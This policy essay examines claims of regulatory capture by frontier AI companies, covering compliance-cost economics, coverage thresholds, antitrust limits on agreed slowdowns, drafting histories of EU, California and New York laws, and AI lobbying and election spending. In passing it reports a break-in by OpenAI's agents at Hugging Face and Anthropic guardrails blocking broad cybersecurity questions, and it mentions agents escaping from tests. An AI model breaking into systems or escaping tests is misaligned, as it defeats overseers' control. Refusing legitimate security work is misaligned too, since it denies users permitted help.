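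Defenders of open-weight models think these rules would hurt those models most. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to big drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug gets through it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* raises the possibility that open-weight models are the real target, since they may be the greatest long-term threat to companies that sell access to closed ones.

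These complaints make a stronger argument together than separately. The leading companies want audits that newcomers can't afford and a government power to block models, whose requirements an open-weight developer would struggle to meet. They also want permission to agree with one another on a slower pace. That agreement would be worth little if a newcomer could overtake the signatories, so the barriers and the agreement would each make the other more valuable.

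### How a costly rule can be profitable

Steven Salop and David Scheffman, two economists, explained in 1983 why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Their article, "Raising Rivals' Costs", showed that a company gains when the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. If the company sells $q$ units, the price rises by $\Delta p$ and its average cost by $\Delta c$, its profit changes by roughly

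$$\Delta\pi \approx q\,(\Delta p - \Delta c)$$

Suppose an incumbent sells 100 million subscriptions a year at $200 each, and a new rule costs it $50 million a year, or 50 cents a subscription. The rule costs its smaller rivals $5 a subscription, so they raise their prices by $3. The incumbent can now raise its price by $3 too without losing customers to them. After paying for the rule, it makes an extra $2.50 on each subscription, or $250 million a year. If the rivals had raised their prices by only 20 cents and the incumbent had matched them, it would have been $30 million a year worse off than before the rule.

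A standard example comes from American coal mining. A small mine operator accused the large, mechanised companies of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large companies would also have paid more, but wages were a much bigger share of costs at mines that still dug coal by hand.

Unlike miners' wages, an AI audit costs about the same however many customers a developer has, so it doesn't make the next subscription more expensive to supply. A rival that stays in business therefore has little reason to raise its price. A fixed cost protects an incumbent mainly by making some rivals quit or never start, so the size of the cost matters a great deal.

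If complying with a disclosure and audit law cost $5 million a year, that would be 10 percent of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue and 1 percent for one with $500 million. For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026 according to Kahn, it would be less than 0.008 percent. The smallest firm might have to give up hiring twenty engineers to pay for compliance. Townhall relies on this reasoning when it calls audits fixed costs that a startup can't absorb.

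### Who has to comply

The reasoning assumes that the startup has to comply, but under most of these rules it wouldn't. Amodei made this point in an August reply to Sacks on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers "while advantaging smaller competitors", and pointed to its exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training budgets. If an exemption works, it reverses Salop and Scheffman's argument. The exempt rivals' costs don't rise, so the market price doesn't either, and the incumbent in the example loses its $50 million.

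Whether it works depends on where the coverage threshold is and what it measures.

| Rule or proposal | Computing test (training operations) | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| European Union, rules for the most advanced models | More than 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption | None |
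| Anthropic, July 2025 | No figure | For example, $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

The effect of OpenAI's plan on competitors is harder to judge. Khan's commentary on OpenAI notes that the plan describes preemption in far more detail than it defines its thresholds, so a new company couldn't be sure from the plan whether the rules would cover it.

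Computing thresholds are easier to judge once they have a price. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, which is about right for Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024. Then 10<sup>26</sup> operations take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600}\approx 69\text{ million chip-hours},$$

which cost about $140 million, and 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $14 million. A real case suggests that these assumptions are reasonable. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the main training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million hours on a variant of the same chip. At $2 an hour, it put the cost at $5.6 million. The run used roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so one of the best open-weight models of its day was below every computing threshold in the table. (The price leaves out salaries and all the experiments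 that came first.)

Newer chips have lowered these costs. Nvidia's B200 is rated at a little over twice the H100's speed at the same numerical precision. If it does 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $4 an hour, 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $123 million. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed again, which would bring the cost to about $60 million. A training run at the European threshold would then cost about $6 million, which many startups can afford.

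Today's leading models need something like 10<sup>27</sup> operations, so matching them would cost at least $600 million for the final training run, even on the cheapest of these assumptions. An extra $5 million for compliance would add less than 1 percent. It is very hard to believe that the paperwork keeps anyone out at the frontier. Ferguson seemed to agree in August. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he was more worried about chips, power and construction, and called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious". But he also thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. If he is right, compliance will become a larger share of the cost of entry, and rules that exclude nobody today could start to keep companies out in a few years.

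Financial tests are the main protection for small firms. A developer that crosses California's computing threshold but earns less than $500 million still has to report incidents and publish basic information about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The $5 million in the example is at most 1 percent of revenue for any company with the full duties, and the firm that would have paid 10 percent is exempt from them. Under an approval process keyed to model size, a startup below the threshold wouldn't need approval, so Townhall seems to have this backwards when it warns that Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups wouldn't.

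Exemptions can also reduce safety. A well-funded laboratory can spend billions on research before it sells anything, and a revenue test would exempt it from the main duties until it has customers. Anthropic's 2026 test and the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would both cover such a laboratory because of its research spending. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal transparency law, also uses research spending to decide who must disclose their approach to severe risks. It uses the number of monthly users to decide who must publish how a model is supposed to behave. Having separate tests seems sensible, since a model can affect millions of people without being especially dangerous, or be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it.

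### How a threshold can fail

A computing threshold with no financial test, like the European one, covers more small companies as computing gets cheaper. The European Commission can raise the threshold, and a provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the riskiest class, but a startup would need to pay lawyers to make that argument. The big companies lobbied against this rule even though it protects entrants the least, which fits poorly with the capture theory.

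LawAI compares thresholds to speed limits. Driving at 66 miles an hour is little different from driving at 65, but a government still has to pick a number, and it should revise it over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Only the legislature can adopt those updates, and the companies with the most to gain from an outdated threshold will be the ones with lobbyists in Sacramento.

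Companies can also reach revenue thresholds quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew more than sevenfold in the first seven and a half months of 2026. A startup growing at that rate would go from $100 million a year to $500 million in a little over six months. SB 53 counts the previous calendar year's revenue, so the company would have some time to prepare.

A more serious problem is that duties can grow while the threshold stays fixed. If compliance costs rise from $5 million to $50 million, a company at the threshold pays 10 percent of its revenue, the same share that made the burden look prohibitive for the startup. Delay could cost even more. A challenger that spends $50 million a month on staff and chips and has only one model to sell would spend $100 million during a two-month wait for a government test, without earning anything from the model. A large company could keep selling its older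 models while it waits. This is the strongest version of Sacks's complaint about queues, and it applies much more to approval and testing than to the disclosure laws now in force.

The deadline in OpenAI's June plan would avoid the queue but let some models go untested. A government could avoid both problems by hiring enough testers. It could also give priority to companies that have no other model on the market.

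Open-weight developers can publish a safety framework and a system card like anyone else, so they can comply with SB 53 fairly easily. But once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, switch it off or stop them from removing its safeguards. A law that requires any of these things will exclude open-weight models above the threshold, however much money the developer has. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their particular risks, but it's unclear how rules would do both when the risk comes from the openness itself.

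Whether such a rule is capture depends on what the model can do. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the developer's inability to ever withdraw it is a good reason to stop its release. For a less dangerous model, the same argument would be a pretext. The comparison with generic drugs leaves out this difference, because a generic has the same active ingredient as a drug that regulators have already approved, whereas an open-weight model is a new product. But American law also lets a generic maker rely on the original drug's safety tests. A regulator could similarly offer a shorter process for an open-weight model that is clearly less capable than models it has already examined and found harmless even without their safeguards.

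That process wouldn't help for long with a model close to the frontier. Townhall puts the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months. Closed models would therefore reach a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities first, and open models would reach it a few months later. If the limit rose with the frontier, open models might never reach it, but a dangerous capability is still dangerous when other models are more capable.

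Excluding open-weight models would also deprive the public of useful tools. Hugging Face needed an AI model to help it analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The American Conservative reports that the guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked broad questions about cybersecurity, so Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

### What happened after Europe's data protection law

There is good evidence that a well-meant technology law can favour large firms. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites before and after that date, recording which outside technology suppliers they used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU.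 They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained share.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Most apps fail, but nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, so with half as many attempts users lose some successful apps too. The researchers estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They didn't try to put a value on the privacy that Europeans gained.

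The results transfer only partly to AI. The GDPR applies to firms of nearly every size, including solo app developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a handful of large companies. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many small advertising firms needed and which Google could collect directly from its own users. Requiring developers to publish a safety framework doesn't take away anything they need to build a model.

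Johnson and his colleagues also found that the fall in suppliers and the rise in concentration had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. That suggests much of the early change came from nervousness about how regulators would use the law. A vague AI law could have the same effect even with a generous threshold.

An exempt AI startup should worry more about the finding on suppliers than the one on apps. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because the websites could be liable for what a supplier did with their visitors' data, and well-known suppliers looked safer. A hospital choosing between two AI models might reason the same way and insist on one that has had an outside audit. A startup exempt from the law would still have to pay for an audit or lose the contract to a company that already had one. Cheaper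 audits would therefore help small firms more than a higher threshold for exemption.

American technology companies had lobbied hard to weaken the GDPR, so the gains of Google and Facebook aren't evidence that they captured it.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Besides rules imposed by a legislature, in September Amodei also wanted the companies to be able to coordinate with one another, and here the accusation of a cartel is a serious one. He wrote that the US government should mediate, "or at least enable", discussions between frontier developers, and would need to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some conversations about safety, as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

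The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

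Even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits, safety might not count as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the court said Congress had already made competition the basic policy of the law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the people at risk are mostly not their customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

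Antitrust law is so strict here because a slowdown can be very profitable. Suppose two developers split a $30 billion annual market equally, and each spends $10 billion a year trying to stay ahead of the other. Each makes $5 billion. If both agree to cut their spending to $4 billion and still split the market equally, each makes $11 billion, or $6 billion more a year. Neither would make the cut alone, because the other would take its customers. Under the agreement, customers pay the same for models that improve more slowly.

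In his essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to reassure a nervous competitor, but cartels offer their members the same assurance. The American Conservative argues that the companies want a slowdown because they are losing money and a slowdown would let them cut spending safely. That explanation fits OpenAI, whose losses were growing in the second quarter of 2026, better than Anthropic. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

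Unlike an ordinary cartel, this agreement might leave the public better off. If faster progress carries a risk of catastrophe, some of the $12 billion that the two developers stop spending would have increased that risk for everyone else. A safety agreement could have exactly the same terms as a cartel, but honest parties would probably care a lot about what happens during the pause and accept an outsider's decision about when it ends.

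A disclosure law is much less suspicious than an agreement to slow down, because companies that comply with it keep competing and new entrants can compete with them. Such an agreement harms customers directly, even if it doesn't affect new entrants. It also gives the companies a reason to want barriers to entry, and Ferguson objected to the combination. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

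Agreements of this kind also need a way to catch cheats, and transparency can provide one. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to the American railway cartels, which lobbied for laws requiring them to publish their rates because secret discounts kept undermining their agreements. Denmark offers a clearer modern example. In 1993 its competition authority began publishing the prices concrete makers actually charged, hoping buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, and economists who studied the case concluded that the sellers had used the figures to stop undercutting one another.

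Safety frameworks and system cards carry little of this risk, since they describe tests and models that are about to be public. Information about future training runs and release dates is more sensitive, and an embedded evaluator would see a lot of it. Felstead discusses a scheme in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. He considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

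An evaluator that works in several AI companies would be wise to keep what it learns in each one strictly separate, because a similar arrangement among hotels has already led to lawsuits. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two cases against casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. In July 2026 an appeals court revived the Atlantic City case because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were feeding private data into the system. Another appeals court had ruled for the Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

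On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The evidence looks thin so far. Praising a competitor's essay isn't a promise to delay a product, and the subscribers would have to show what better models they missed. A federal judge recently threw out a claim that Google's deals with other companies had held back search engines, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better ones would have existed without the deals.

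The subscribers don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If they did, they would probably lose, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one meant to hurt their rivals. In one of the leading cases, railways lobbied against truckers. Another involved the coal companies from Salop and Scheffman's example. Antitrust law can therefore stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down, but it gives a startup almost no protection against a law that those companies persuade Congress to pass.

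### What the government could change

Antitrust officials from both parties doubt that the companies need an exemption to talk about safety. Mondaq quotes Ferguson, as well as Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Warning a competitor about a flaw in a model, or about a way that agents escape from tests, looks very similar, but agreeing on release dates doesn't. OpenAI's Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

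If the companies can already share warnings, a waiver is useful mainly for discussing the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the narrow one in Amodei's essay. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

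Having an official present wouldn't make an agreement legal. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. The antitrust agencies can reassure a company by publishing guidance or saying that they don't intend to challenge a particular plan, but neither would bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers.

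Congress has sometimes allowed competitors to cooperate under supervision. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government has approved and monitors. A supervised agreement on AI could be open to public comment, expire after a fixed time and bar discussion of prices or customers. That would be far safer than a general waiver, although the companies would still write the first draft.

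A law that orders every frontier developer to wait would avoid the problem. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy, so the antitrust risk would largely disappear. Smaller companies could argue about the terms in public before the law passed, and a court could review how an agency applied it. Amodei's speed limit in November took this form. He had written in September that regulation was the most effective way to set the pace because it would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate.

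## Have AI companies weakened the rules that were meant for them?

Entry barriers are still mostly a prediction, because governments have adopted few of the rules that could create them. There is more evidence of corrosive capture, in which companies weaken the rules meant for them. Several AI laws have both an early draft and a final version, so anyone can see which duties lawmakers removed, which companies wanted them removed and who else did. But sponsors often put demands in a first draft that they expect to trade away, so a bill that shrinks before the vote may only reflect ordinary bargaining.

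### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by use. A system for screening job applicants would count as "high-risk" and carry strict duties, but the draft had no special rules for models with many possible uses. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the council of EU governments, proposed bringing these general-purpose systems into the law. Trade associations responded that September with a joint statement, BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, asking for the law to concentrate on high-risk uses. In a white paper the same month, OpenAI told officials that it already did much of what the law was meant to achieve, such as monitoring how customers used its models.

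Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents that TIME had obtained under freedom of information rules to show that OpenAI had repeatedly argued that systems like GPT-3 should not count as high-risk. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* notes that amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That text dropped the idea that general-purpose systems are inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties.

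The story embarrassed OpenAI because Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency a month earlier. The contrast is a little unfair, since the white paper came eight months before the testimony and ChatGPT was released in between. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* quotes the company's reply that EU policymakers had asked for its comments. But in May 2023 Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the law as it was then drafted, though he took this back within days.

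The last fight came that November, when France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct. France had its own startup to protect, Mistral. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) point out in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become a shareholder in Mistral and its adviser. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts who also described attempts to raise the computing threshold for the strictest duties and to widen the exemption for open-source models. The three governments mostly failed, and the Act became law in 2024 with binding duties for general-purpose models.

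OpenAI and its allies got the change they most wanted to the French proposal, but they still ended up with duties that were not in the 2021 draft. The US government had also taken their side. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes the government's warning that a supplier may know little about how customers use a general-purpose system, which would make some of the duties impossible to meet. Perhaps American companies had already persuaded their government, but the argument is partly right. A developer can't manage the risks of a hospital's triage software that it has never seen, but it can test its own model for dangerous abilities, and the final law requires developers of the most advanced models to do so.

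### The code of practice

The Act left the details for these models to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025. Nearly a thousand participants could comment, but model developers also had their own workshops with the experts. Birhane and colleagues repeat a complaint that each draft diluted the code further, until protections for human rights became optional. The clearest example is large-scale discrimination, which was among the main risks for companies to assess in the first draft, but by the third, in March 2025, had moved to a list of risks for them to consider.

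The developers had an obvious interest in this change, because biased models are a much more common problem than models that help make a pathogen. There are other explanations. The experts may have thought discrimination belonged elsewhere in the law, since the strictest duties apply only to the most capable models and a small model can discriminate as badly as a large one. The Trump administration was also pressing the Commission to drop the code. The parts on catastrophic risk survived fairly well, including outside evaluation, with some exceptions, which may be one reason Meta refused to sign. Overall, the code was narrowed more than it was weakened. Some of the experts in Wei's interviews feared this kind of regulation, which protects one public goal and neglects the others.

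The EU has since loosened the Act itself. Birhane and colleagues criticise the Commission for taking up the industry's call to "simplify" a law that hadn't fully taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late, which is a decent reason for a delay. But one of Wei's interviewees suspected that some companies were deliberately slowing the bodies that write those standards.

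### California's two bills

Anthropic bargained over SB 1047 in public. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and an early version would have created a state agency for frontier models, made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, and let the attorney general sue over unsafe practices before they hurt anyone. In July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. In August, amendments removed the agency and the perjury clause, took away most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one of "reasonable care". Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

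Dropping the perjury clause did the public very little harm. Losing the power to sue before a catastrophe mattered more, because a lawsuit afterward comes too late to prevent it. The amended bill still had a duty of care and yearly outside audits, and it was much stronger than any AI law California has passed since.

Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it singled out models by size and cost although smaller ones might be just as dangerous in a sensitive job. That criticism is fair, but it is an argument for a broader bill, and the one Newsom signed a year later also starts from a computing threshold. Besides the companies that opposed the bill, Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress wanted a veto, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who was starting an AI company. Newsom then chose Li as one of three leaders of the expert group that recommended disclosure.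 Her appointment is a possible example of academic capture, though the startup may not have influenced her opinion.

The legislature also weakened Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, before passing it. The July 2025 version required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. The final law grants a small part of this request by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Trade associations lobbied against the bill throughout, but Wiener had reason enough to trim it without their pressure, because he needed the signature of the governor who had vetoed his previous bill. In June 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both published plans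 for a federal law that would require outside audits, which California's law still doesn't.

### New York's late rewrite

The RAISE Act changed most after the legislature passed it in June 2025. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the bill then awaiting Governor Hochul's signature as prohibiting the release of "high-risk models" and requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from 2 percent of revenue to 0.2 percent.

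While Hochul was deciding whether to sign, a campaign group funded by technology investors announced a multimillion-dollar effort to defeat the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. The group, Leading the Future, called the bill a clear example of the uninformed state laws that would help China win. About a week before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

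Hochul had reasons for the rewrite that don't depend on lobbying. Matching California's law spares companies from following two sets of rules, and a ban on models with an "unreasonable" risk is hard to enforce if nobody knows how to measure the risk. The rewrite also added an office that can make rules, and New York's deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's. Still, of all these drafting histories, this one looks most like corrosive capture. Matching California doesn't explain why the deal settled on the weaker state's penalties, and the governor removed the one clause that could have stopped a release while the industry was campaigning against the bill.

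### The campaign against state laws

AI companies wouldn't need to amend state laws one by one if they could block them altogether. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI proposed regulatory relief, including protection from state AI laws, in return for cooperating with the federal government. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on most such laws as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze.

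Supporters tried again that autumn, when Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, announced $10 million of advertising for a single federal rule that would preempt state laws, Lau and colleagues report. Congress still didn't act, so Trump signed an executive order in December. It directed the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*. The order also threatened some states' broadband grants. Only Congress or a court can override a state's law, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order when they describe it as a ban on state AI regulation. SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order.

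There are reasonable arguments for a single national rule, and Trump and many Republicans believed in it without lobbyists having to persuade them. But the 2025 freeze is hard to defend as a simpler way of regulating the same risks, because it included no federal safety standard.

Carpenter's standard of proof requires both intent and an actual shift in policy. The campaign's backers advertised their intent, but policy hardly shifted. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that the companies had failed to persuade Congress to bar state AI rules. The threat may still have made legislators timid, and New York's rewrite is the main reason to think that it did.

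### Three attempts to study influence

Drafting histories show what changed, but they seldom show why. Researchers have tried to get at the why in three quite different ways.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups who had seen AI companies influence policy. Experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss, in 15 interviews. They named advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13, academic capture in 10, and information management, the selective release or withholding of facts, in 9. They mentioned using regulation to hold back competitors in only three. One expert thought barriers to entry didn't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

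Most of the interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small, partly chosen for convenience, and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how many interviews a mechanism came up in, not how well it works.

Some outside evidence supports the experts on agenda-setting. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But one hearing was for insiders, and people who have left a company can be its harshest critics.

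Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to sponsoring events, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. This high count depends heavily on how the articles were chosen. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had put together because the articles concerned capture, and 40 percent of those involved lobbying. Of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search, 3 percent did.

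The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then discussed their differences until they agreed. The most common mechanisms included disregarding and misinterpreting existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, but a company can break copyright law without influencing a policymaker. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs, so the study is more useful as a list of things to look for.

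The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested information capture more directly. It collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from civil society groups and universities had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. These results are not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence.

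Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. They expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight commenters, more of them civil society groups than businesses, made 55 percent of the self-citations.

This is good evidence against a crude version of the theory, but it leaves Wagner's version mostly untested. Wagner worried about sheer volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also left out extra attachments, where a company might well put its studies. They could not test whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals had produced no regulation. A company that can get a private meeting also has less need to write a well-sourced comment.

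### What the companies spend

There is little official record of those meetings, but companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying. More than 3,500 people lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying that year on all subjects, more than any other company, followed by Amazon with $17.89 million, Alphabet with $13.10 million and Microsoft with $9.36 million (*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* has the full list).

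The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying, but their spending is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying spending was about 13 cents for every $1,000 of revenue, based on the rate it was earning in August.

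Lobbying totals like these are weak evidence of whether companies have weakened the rules. Exame points out that a filing lists the subjects a company raised, but not which side it took or whether it won. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on chip export controls, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants them tightened, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips. Anthropic also had a new reason to talk to officials after the government halted the launch of one of its models in June over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

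Filings are more useful for checking a company's public statements. OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Lehane has said the company could work with its rivals on safety without a waiver. The filing and his statement are consistent if OpenAI was only asking for clearer guidance, but someone in Congress should ask whether it was.

### A divided industry goes to the polls

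Far more money goes into elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it (Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)).

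In February 2026, Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic later accounted for half of the $80 million that the group's main fund had raised. Some of the other donors to Public First's network are anonymous. Meta set aside $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

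| Group | Main known funders | What it wants | Spending on the 2026 elections | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | One light federal rule in place of state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stricter rules, with states free to act | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

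These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Federal filings up to October 20 show smaller sums, about $34 million for Leading the Future's network and $39 million for groups that favour stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where technology-funded groups reportedly spent more than $27 million. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Bores. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million to support him, and smaller groups added several million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against reading this as a simple victory for the industry's money. The losing side had spent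 more, and Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

Defeating Bores may still have been worth the money if it frightened other legislators. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, accusing Leading the Future of trying to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. This kind of influence is very hard to detect because its result would be bills that legislators never introduced.

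By November there was little sign of fear. Leading the Future's high success rate comes largely from backing candidates in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost. It spent more than $4 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. In September, Brockman had pulled out of giving another $25 million, and OpenAI had promised to support state legislation until Congress acted. Voters who elected Democrats were mostly reacting to issues other than AI, but the result shows that money couldn't protect the industry's allies in a bad year.

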